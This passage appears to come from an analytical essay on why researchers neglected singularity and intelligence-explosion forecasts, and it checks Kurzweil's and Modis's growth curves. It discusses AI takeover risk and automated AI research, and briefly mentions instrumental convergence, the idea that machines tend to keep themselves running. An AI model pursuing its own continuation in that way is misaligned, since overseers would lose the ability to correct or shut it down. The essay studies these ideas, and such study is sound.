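By 2016 the debate had shifted to what AI researchers believed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn public attention to the dangers of very capable AI, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought journalists were misrepresenting expert opinion. In March 2016 the AAAI, on his behalf, asked 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for their work, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" It used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

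| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

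Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about threats, and someone can think superintelligence is forty years off and still be very worried about it. Russell, for example, was worried but had ticked "more than 25 years" in answer to Etzioni's question. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that an earlier survey, which did ask about harm, had found many experts who thought a bad outcome quite possible.

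They were right about the headline. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, so the largest group in the table could include people whose estimates differed by centuries. Only the 20 fellows who chose "never", a quarter of those who replied, had clearly rejected the forecast. But Etzioni had some evidence for a narrower claim, because none of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years. That period ended in March 2026, and researchers writing about superintelligence in September 2026 still treated it as something to come, so the fellows appear to have been right about that.

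The reply came less than two months after the article, which is not slow. But the dispute was about opinion, and neither the question nor the answers covered whether machines that improve machines would produce an intelligence explosion.

### Researchers change their minds

Hofstadter publicly changed his own position in a podcast interview posted in June 2023. He said he had thought it possible in principle for computers to rival or even surpass human intelligence, but had expected this to be hundreds of years away, too distant to concern him. Kasparov's defeat unsettled him, followed by programs that beat the best Go players, then machine translation, and finally systems such as GPT-4, which he found hard to dismiss as mechanical. He now thought machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked how soon, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty,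 and part of him did not know. He found the prospect terrifying and thought about it every day.

Hofstadter changed his estimate of the timing because of what programs could do, and he gave no sign of having come to trust exponential curves, so his reversal does not fully vindicate Kurzweil. He also admitted that he had been completely caught off guard, which should lower our confidence in his new estimate as well as his old one. His reversal does show that one of the few academics who had studied the forecasts carefully, and for a long time, had been much too confident that they were early by centuries.

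Other researchers stayed sceptical about the methods. Another AAAI presidential panel, led by the association's then president Francesca Rossi, reported on the future of AI research in March 2025. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The question concerned only one route to AGI, though journalists often cite the figure as a verdict on AGI in general. A researcher who expected a new method within a year could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI soon. Respondents also had to decide for themselves which approaches counted as current, and the field's methods keep changing.

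Research on intelligence explosions became ordinary work at about this time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported on an expert workshop about the same possibility. Forethought published a mathematical study arguing that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. By August 2026 the word "singularity" had also lost some of its stigma in the industry. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that leaders of AI companies were saying the singularity had arrived or was arriving.

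On 28 September 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a warning that would have been hard to imagine when Horvitz's panel met. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. As Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) notes, they also include people from outside computer science, such as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek.

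The argument is essentially Good's, with numerical estimates added. A few thousand people now do research at the frontier of AI. Once AI systems reach expert level, the computing power that a single company already owns could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and those could build better successors. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports an estimate that, if nothing held the process back, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's advance would take about five weeks. Anthropic's figures are cited as evidence that this process is starting. They show that AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

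That figure is a company's measurement of its own work, and it may overstate AI's share of progress because the remaining 74% of tasks may include those that limit how fast progress can go. The authors are more careful than the headlines. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they call an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs could each prevent it. Exame adds that training a large model takes three months or more, and a loop cannot run faster than its slowest step. The authors believe the explosion has not begun but the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point.

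They also avoid naming a year for it. The closest they come, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, is mentioning tentative extrapolations which suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That makes the paper harder to score than Good's or Kurzweil's forecasts, though somebody could turn the 2028 milestone into a question with fixed rules.

Horvitz also signed the 2026 paper. He had chaired the panel that found the idea of an intelligence explosion unconvincing in 2009, and seventeen years later he helped to ask heads of government to plan for one. It would be unfair to call this a reversal, because the 2009 report gave the panel's collective view and the 2026 paper claims only that an explosion is possible enough to prepare for. He and the others signed in a personal capacity, but several of them work for companies that sell the technology,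 so they see the evidence early and also have a stake in whether people believe the technology is powerful.

The paper's 22 authors do not speak for the whole field either. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in writing it, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. There are also fewer authors than the 26 contributions Chalmers received in 2012, when the discussion was mostly among philosophers and enthusiasts. But the kind of people writing about the singularity has changed. The head of a leading AI laboratory hardly mentioned the subject when speaking at a singularity conference in 2006, whereas the chief scientist of a leading AI company put his name to a warning about it in 2026.

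## Why did many researchers decline to engage?

In 2007 Hofstadter told *American Scientist* why he had left the singularity out of *I Am a Strange Loop*, his new book on the self. He had told someone who asked, "Frankly, because it sort of disgusts me," and he also did not want to deal with science-fiction scenarios. He called the books by Kurzweil and Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", which were hard to separate because neither man was stupid. His own book was about what human beings are now, for readers alive now, and he did not think machines with human-level intelligence were on the horizon.

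That answer combines several reasons, which should be judged differently. A researcher who ignored the forecasts because he thought the event was far away was relying on an estimate, which could be right or wrong. If he ignored them because they were embarrassing, he had made no estimate, so his silence isn't evidence about whether they were true. Hofstadter was also unusual in having organised two symposia on the subject, though he kept it out of this book. We still need to explain why most academics kept it out of their journals before 2010.

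### What a reply costs

Stating a singularity forecast takes far less work than answering one. Kurzweil, for example, argued that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. The science journalist John Horgan quotes this in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* as a claim out of step with science. A full answer would have to check the compression and then ask whether a genome holds the design of a brain in the sense an engineer needs. A genome works only inside a cell that can already read it, and a brain takes years of growth and learning to become useful. A developmental biologist might therefore accept the byte count and still reject the conclusion. All that work would address only one step in one chapter. Horgan instead pointed to the poor medical results of the Human Genome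 Project and a string of failed Alzheimer's treatments, which show that biology is hard but don't identify the error in Kurzweil's argument.

*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) responds in more detail to a different claim, that brains would soon communicate with computers as fast as people speak. In 2002 a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, and four years later, 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected the speed of speech by 2020. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, replied that users had to concentrate hard to send the bits, and that nobody could remove that effort without knowing much more about how thoughts relate to processes in the brain. This is a good objection, but it doesn't address whether machines could design better machines, so someone could accept it and still believe in the intelligence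 explosion.

Nordmann also suggested why the forecasters met so little resistance. He wrote that scientists greet extraordinary claims from within their own discipline with scepticism and even indignation. But in a project that joins several disciplines, the physiologist has to trust the electronics engineer, and both may have to trust an economist. They also need one another to win the grant. He saw "little incentive to challenge outrageous claims" in such projects. He gave no data for this, but it fits what happened in 1961, when demographers could judge nearly every part of von Foerster's formula themselves and attacked it within months.

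Even a researcher willing to do the work had nowhere obvious to publish it. A neuroscientist who showed that Kurzweil was too optimistic about copying brains would have told other neuroscientists little they did not already know. No discipline covered the whole question, so no department had a reason to hire or promote people for answering it. Sceptics may still have this problem. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts the academic literature on the dangers of AI with the arguments against worrying about them, which critics make mostly in blog posts and opinion pieces and on social media.

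If researchers kept quiet because replying brought no reward, an invitation should have been enough to make them write, and on at least two occasions it was. When the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* asked for replies to Chalmers, it received enough for two special issues. The other, informal occasion followed Jaron Lanier's essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), which attacked the belief that computers would overwhelm humanity in about 2020. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had noticed that technologists talked about this prospect while natural scientists mostly did not. He could not imagine the biologist Richard Dawkins or the philosopher Daniel Dennett speculating about nanorobots taking over the planet: "It seems beneath their dignity." But Edge, the website that carried the essay, also published responses from Dennett and the physicists Freeman Dyson and Lee Smolin, among others.

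The effort of replying explains researchers' silence about Kurzweil much better than their silence about Good. Philosophers could have examined Good's central step, from human-level machines to far cleverer ones, without knowing any chip physics or brain scanning, and they do not usually avoid a subject because it lacks practical reward. Yet hardly any took it up for forty-five years. Either something else put them off or they had never come across the argument.

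### Keeping science apart from prophecy

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists publicly separate their work from its rivals and what they gain by it. Philosophers had long looked instead for a feature that all science has and nothing else does, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle refute a theory. Gieryn defined boundary work as attributing selected characteristics to science, such as particular methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity as "non-science". Scientists who succeed gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

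One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British science offered few careers. The church was one of his rivals. The authorities had called for national prayers during a cattle plague, a cholera epidemic and the Prince of Wales's typhoid, and when the prince recovered, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, which nobody ever ran, to compare a hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for its patients. He also had to compete with engineers, because many people believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the Industrial Revolution without help from science. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and tied to evidence when he argued against the clergy, but he stressed theory when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn concluded that science has no single fixed boundary, because scientists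 redraw it to suit the rival they face.

AI researchers had more reason than most scientists to avoid engaging with singularity forecasts. Their field had promised a great deal and had twice lost support when it failed to deliver. The British government cut funding after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a 1973 report, and American defence agencies also reduced theirs in the 1970s. Then, at the end of the 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. People in the field call these periods "AI winters". Anyone who had lived through one had a reason to present AI as engineering applied to well-defined problems, and to leave speculation about machines that surpass humanity to novelists. Lanier complained in 2000 that the field kept selling itself under new names, such as "expert systems" and "intelligent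 agents", but researchers trying to escape a damaged reputation might well have done the same.

Thrun's talk at the 2006 summit, which was about his driverless car, also looks like boundary work, but he had won a race with the car and may just as well have wanted to discuss it. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a scientist is avoiding a subject or prefers another one, so testimony matters more here.

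The most direct evidence comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025. A PhD student told them that academics who raised the intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely. A researcher at a leading AI company said that in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. Another company researcher thought "singularity" was a good word, but first conceded that people mock it. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise are assumed not to know enough. Field and colleagues attribute this culture partly to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

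This is weak evidence that the AI winters were a cause. The remark about funding came from someone in industry describing universities, and it doesn't show that anyone had lost a grant. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and researchers who avoid the subject probably avoid interviews about it too. The interviews also took place at least fifteen years after the period in question. Good's paper appeared in 1965, when some leading AI researchers were making bold predictions of their own. A funding cut that followed Lighthill's report eight years later cannot explain why they ignored him in the 1960s.

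There is better evidence that local culture matters in some way. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications. Participants with German and British experience also contrasted the scepticism they had seen there with attitudes in Silicon Valley. Researchers in all these places can read the same papers, so if they reach different conclusions, something besides the published evidence must be influencing them. But the comparison rests on a handful of people, and those who work inside the American companies see results that others don't.

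Boundary work can be honest, and it sometimes comes with a real argument. Severin Field, who led the interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts and asked them to comment on short readings about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes one respondent who objected to a reading that extended a trend into the future, writing that "Anyone with a scientific brain" knows this cannot be done. That is a claim about who counts as a scientist, but the respondent also pointed out that Moore's law, extended far enough, yields transistors smaller than the smallest length that has a meaning in physics. This is a fair objection to extending a trend forever, though not to extending it for five years.

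### The religious label

The most familiar way to place singularity forecasts outside science is to call them a religion. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes *IEEE Spectrum* describing the singularity as "the Rapture for geeks". In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven. *Spectrum* asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people alive today will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." It then cited specious reasoning and a flawed grasp of neuroscience, but its first answer had already allowed readers to dismiss the belief without considering those arguments. Horgan calls the singularity a cult. He adds that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

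Some scholars support the comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci drew on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life, and found that the rhetoric of Kurzweil and Moravec closely resembles Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the believer is trapped in a divided universe and expects to pass into a new world and live forever in a glorious new body. Geraci and Robinson name ancient texts with the same structure, including 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Kurzweil himself wrote of the need for a new religion in his 2005 book. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's reading to current technology enthusiasts.

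A label like this can silence critics as well as believers. Horgan mentions Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who disputed Kurzweil's trends and argued that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Huebner was a fellow sceptic and his claim was specific enough for others to check, yet Horgan wrote, "This guy sounds as kooky as Kurzweil." This is only one remark by one journalist, but a physicist who read it might reasonably have concluded that arguing against the singularity was nearly as bad for his reputation as arguing for it.

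Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, thinks that the resemblance to religion casts some doubt on singularity forecasts, and raises the argument that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He also notes that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, can point to technical achievements. The doubt seems fair for Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life, which people have always wanted to believe, but it is much weaker for Good's forecast, which did not promise anyone a new body.

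Geraci's work also suggests that religious associations may have attracted funding, even if researchers feared they would threaten it. According to the description of *Apocalyptic AI*, apocalyptic thinking about AI influenced the US National Science Foundation and helped make robotics and AI research a priority. If so, a roboticist who thought Moravec's prophecies absurd had a practical reason not to say so.

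### The fear of feeding the hype

Some scholars object to debating the forecasts at all. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who discuss the consequences of technologies that may never exist. Their arguments start with an "if", a barely possible development, and end with a "then", a consequence presented as needing attention now, and the reader forgets the "if" along the way. For example, if medicine could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Enthusiasts drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts that immortality is coming as an accomplice to murder.

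Nordmann blames opponents as well as supporters of human enhancement for giving the impression that it is on its way. He describes an anthology whose first part makes the case for enhancement and whose second part examines that case critically. Both parts give readers this impression by arguing over whether enhancement is desirable. He thinks ethical concern is limited, and that critics who devote it to implausible futures have less for what is already happening.

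Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, similarly objects to "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and merely calls them dangerous. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to warnings about artificial general intelligence. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a commentary on his 2024 essay, reports his criticism that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which are not yet harming anyone.

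This argument gives researchers a respectable reason to stay out of debates about what a superintelligent machine would do, but not to avoid asking whether such a machine is likely. Nordmann wants more attention paid to that question. He says that the editors of the enhancement anthology should first have tried to find out which new capabilities people might face, and a year later he published an attack on Kurzweil's curves. The worry is also a strange explanation for silence, because its main advocates complain that their colleagues talk about speculative technology too much. And if a forecast proves right, scholars who waited for the technology to arrive will have missed the chance to influence it with their advice.

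### Denial or sound judgement

Russell, who replied to Etzioni's survey, has accused some of his colleagues of denial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him comparing their position to driving towards a cliff and counting on running out of petrol before reaching it. People who have spent their careers building intelligent machines would find it painful to conclude that success could be a disaster, so they have a motive to think that success is remote or that the danger is exaggerated.

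*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down disputes about AI risk into chains of argument, counts six speakers who, like Russell, accuse researchers or institutions of complacency or denial. Their agreement is not evidence that he is right. The paper also records one speaker who attributes the fear of extinction to male anxiety about status. Either side can question the other's motives, and a person with a bad motive may still be right.

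Field and colleagues' interviews fit poorly with the simple version of Russell's charge, that denial protects researchers' livelihoods. If that were so, the researchers with the most to lose should be the most dismissive, and the interviews found something close to the opposite. All the interviewees at the leading AI companies took part in discussions of machines that improve machines, and they reported that such conversations were encouraged at work. The academics were more sceptical. Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, the academics may still have reputations to protect, and believers may be more likely to join the companies in the first place.

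Field's survey also fits this explanation poorly. While 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time. Most seem to have accepted that there was something to worry about, but many had not read much about it. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

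Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than real disagreement. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom read about it. Field tried to change minds by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts, including one by Russell and an ordinary magazine article for comparison. Opinions changed too little to show any effect. However, less than five minutes of reading is a weak test, and the survey may not represent the field because about one in ten of those contacted responded.

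Hofstadter both hoped and expected that AI was far off, so his view could have been motivated reasoning. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he was very glad that AI still had a long way to go. He would not want to be around when it arrived, and preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". By 2023 he no longer expected AI to be far off, though he still hated the prospect of its arrival, so his hopes cannot have entirely controlled his beliefs.

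The kinder explanation is that researchers judged the forecasts premature and worked on other problems. Scientists have perhaps forty working years and want problems they can make progress on, and in 2000 nobody could run an experiment on a machine that designed its own successor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did engage with Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Far*, and credited him with knowing that every exponential eventually levels off. But he disagreed with Kurzweil's view of history as steady progress with occasional setbacks. He saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed.

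Today's sceptics also give technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, which Field and colleagues heard in 16 of the 25 interviews. Participants named a shortage of computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in 5. Some thought that machines would learn to carry out research long before they could tell a promising idea from a mediocre one. These objections are specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong, which counts in their favour. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember the objections of two and four years earlier and have seen them proved false. If sceptics keep replacing each failed objection with a new one and never become less confident, their judgement will be harder to trust.

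The judgement that it was too early to engage explains only part of the silence, even if it was sound. A researcher who thinks an event is a century away will give it low priority, but academics often write about remote and even impossible things. Chalmers made his name partly with arguments about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. "Too early" was also a forecast, and most of those who made it never attached a date or a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts as they can score Good's.

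### Who gains from the forecasts

Forecasters were well rewarded. Horgan lists Kurzweil's books, films, lectures, Pentagon consulting and a company selling longevity supplements. Kurzweil had also set up Singularity University with help from Google's founders, and its courses cost up to $25,000. Horgan began to wonder whether Kurzweil still believed what he was selling, although he had found Kurzweil "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008. Kurzweil could be sincere, and even right, and still have a conflict of interest. Whatever their motives, forecasters who could sell books and courses had good reason to keep repeating their claims in public, while a critic who had refuted a claim once gained little by doing so again.

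Far more money is involved now. Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the leading laboratories have an incentive to over-promise because they answer to investors, while academics answer to reviewers. A startup founder said that a laboratory needs to raise "another $20 billion every year" and that managing investors' expectations was essential to getting it. An academic who hears a company in that position predict an intelligence explosion may take the prediction for advertising and see no need to answer it.

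Commercial interest cannot explain all of the warnings, though. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* has 22 authors, and only four list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. One of those four also holds a university post. The rest list universities, policy institutes and other organisations. Affiliations do not show shareholdings or consulting fees, but a company hoping to avoid regulation would also have reason to keep quiet about such a danger.

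Researchers in universities could face social disapproval for believing too much, but inside the technology industry, money and enthusiasm may have discouraged dissent. Lanier wrote in 2000 that many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming takeover, and that most of them took it for granted that computers could be conscious. He said his own refusal to treat computers as beings that deserve empathy was "unpopular and even resented" where he worked and socialised.

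### How the explanations compare

Nobody seems to have measured directly why researchers stayed out of the subject before 2010. Field and colleagues come closest, but they asked how AI research might become automated and what to do about it, and the remarks on ridicule and funding came up incidentally. Field's survey measured beliefs and familiarity, not whether anyone had wanted to write about an intelligence explosion and decided against it. Any ranking of the reasons therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

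The best-supported explanation is that criticising the forecasts belonged to no academic field and brought no reward. The evidence is that academics wrote when editors asked them to, while demographers, whose field covered von Foerster's question, responded to him without being asked. The broader forecasts also took a lot of work to answer, which made the problem worse. The next best-supported explanation is that researchers thought the claims were premature. Hofstadter gave this as one of his reasons, the AAAI panel of 2009 took a similar view, and sceptics can still support it with technical arguments. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since a researcher who thinks an event is remote needs a bigger reward to write about it.

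Fear of ridicule ranks third. Several people have described it, and the religious label encouraged it, but the clearest testimony is recent. The AI winters are a plausible source of that fear only after 1973. Denial ranks lower because most of the evidence for it is accusations from the other side, and the worry about feeding hype ranks last. The forecasters' commercial interests do more to explain why the claims spread than why so few academics answered them, so they belong on a separate list.

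Many people who worked in AI during the 1980s and 1990s are still alive, so for a few more years an interviewer could ask them directly whether they had read Good or Vinge, whether they ever considered replying, and what stopped them. Their memories would be influenced by later events, so old referees' reports and rejected grant applications would be better evidence, if anyone has kept them.

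## Do the historical curves support a dated singularity?

Kurzweil published the arithmetic behind his 2045 date, so critics could check it. He combined how much computing a dollar buys, how much computing a brain does, and how far machines would have to exceed all human brains before he called it a singularity. He supports his wider claim that change has been accelerating all along with a separate chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web.

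### From dollars to 2045

Kurzweil measures price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. *Merging of Mind and Machine*, in Scientific American, says it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, attributes the shorter doubling times to growth in both knowledge and spending. Better computers help people learn to build still better ones, which produces ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, and the two together produce double exponential growth. This explanation assumes that doubling the world's computing power doubles the speed at which people learn to improve it. Kurzweil thinks his assumptions are conservative, but his main evidence for them is that the resulting curve fits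 the data.

The fitted curve is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.5. Six times that is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ calculations per second as the computation needed to imitate what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second per connection, and 10³ calculations per signal. He multiplied the lower figure by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ for the human race.

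| Computing power | Price | Year on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | One cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) uses the book's main text to reconstruct the remaining steps to a date for the Singularity. The book projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's production will equal a billion times all human brains. Kurzweil then writes, "I set the date for the Singularity", and gives 2045.

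AI Impacts did not see why the change should require a factor of a billion, since machines equal to the whole human race would presumably be disruptive enough. The factor also seems to have little effect on the date. Kurzweil used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but Penguin, describing his later book, puts the increase at a millionfold by the same year. A requirement a thousand times smaller should be met about ten doublings earlier. The appendix also gives 2049 as the date when 10²⁶ calculations per second will reach a certain price, while the main text gives the mid-2040s for the same price.

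An error in the brain estimate would have a fairly small effect on the forecast date, because the curve assumes rapid progress. If a brain really needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second, the curve reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2031 instead of 2023. But if price-performance doubled only every two years, the same error would delay the date by twenty years.

### Has computing kept to the curve?

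Kurzweil still relies on the price curve. The NZ Herald describes him showing a chart of the computing power a dollar had bought over 85 years and saying the line explained why the Singularity was only 20 years away. Readers can use his own figures to check whether the doublings are still getting faster.

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computing as it had when he was a student at MIT, roughly forty years earlier. He expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years. A billionfold gain is thirty doublings, so the average doubling time would have to fall from about sixteen months to ten.

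In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, Kurzweil puts the gain in price-performance between 1939 and a current Nvidia chip at 75 quadrillion-fold, or 56 doublings. If the early doublings took two or three years each, as he had written, those since 1966 have again averaged about sixteen months. On the 2005 curve, the total gain by 2024 would have been about seven times larger. That is a small miss over 85 years and leaves computing only a few years behind schedule, so exponential growth in price-performance has held up well.

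The date depends on a further acceleration, which has not appeared. Price-performance would have to double every five or six months to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. If it doubled every sixteen months, the same increase would take forty years and end in the early 2070s.

Even these comparisons may overstate the trend, because Kurzweil picked both machines in each one, and modern AI chips gain some of their speed by doing less precise arithmetic than older computers did.

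### Milestones that crowd towards the present

The milestone chart plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. Kurzweil gives two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the time by ten, the points fall near a straight line.

Theodore Modis, the physicist who had collected much of the data, became one of the chart's harshest critics. People remember recent events better than distant ones, which is an obvious objection to the chart. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook or the internet in a thousand years. If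 events seem less important the longer ago they happened, he wrote, that alone could produce the crowding of recent milestones on the chart.

Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 900 and 90 years, each covering nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, and they lie on a straight line in a chart like Kurzweil's. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, with the events crowding towards 1500.

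Kurzweil had anticipated the complaint and argued that the line did not depend on his own selection, because he had combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But the compilers all lived at about the same time and would share a bias towards their own era, which adding more lists does not remove. The lists were also not fully independent. Modis says that he received one without dates and filled them in himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. A third source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

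Modis also had to turn the gaps between milestones into a measure of change. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones were about equally important. Change is then a constant divided by the gap, so shorter gaps mean more change regardless of what happened during them.

He fitted two curves to the result, an exponential and one that rises and then falls. They forecast very different dates for the next five milestones.

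| Next milestone | Exponential | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential curve, milestones would have been six days apart by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. Neither happened. Modis's list includes the printing press and the steam engine, and even a generous historian would struggle to find five developments of that size between 2009 and 2021. His preferred curve has not clearly proved accurate either. If people eventually rank the AI systems of the early 2020s with the steam engine, the next milestone came about a decade earlier than that curve predicted.

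Some of the acceleration is surely real, since nobody thinks forgotten inventions explain the whole difference between the Stone Age and the era of industrial laboratories. But the chart can't be used to date a singularity, because Modis himself put the method's uncertainty at possibly more than twenty years, which is too wide to choose between 2025 and 2045.

### An exponential has no knee

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", after which growth would quickly become explosive. Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no knee, and Modis shows that the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. If a quantity starts at 1 and keeps doubling, then on a chart that stops after ten doublings, it rises above a tenth of the chart's height between the sixth and seventh doublings. On a chart that continues to twenty, this happens between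 the sixteenth and seventeenth. A person at any point on the curve can therefore draw a chart that puts the knee just ahead.

Kurzweil's best defence is that he defined the knee of the curve as the stage when a trend becomes noticeable, which depends on the observers rather than the curve's shape. His example is lily pads that double every few days and go from covering under 1% of a lake to all of it in seven doublings. The definition makes sense here because we can compare the pads with the size of the lake. But the lake also limits their growth, which is a problem for the forecast. To date a technological singularity this way, we would need to know the equivalent limit for technology.

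The objection was correct when critics made it, and later events can't change that. It removes one reason for thinking the early twenty-first century is special, but the underlying growth remains.

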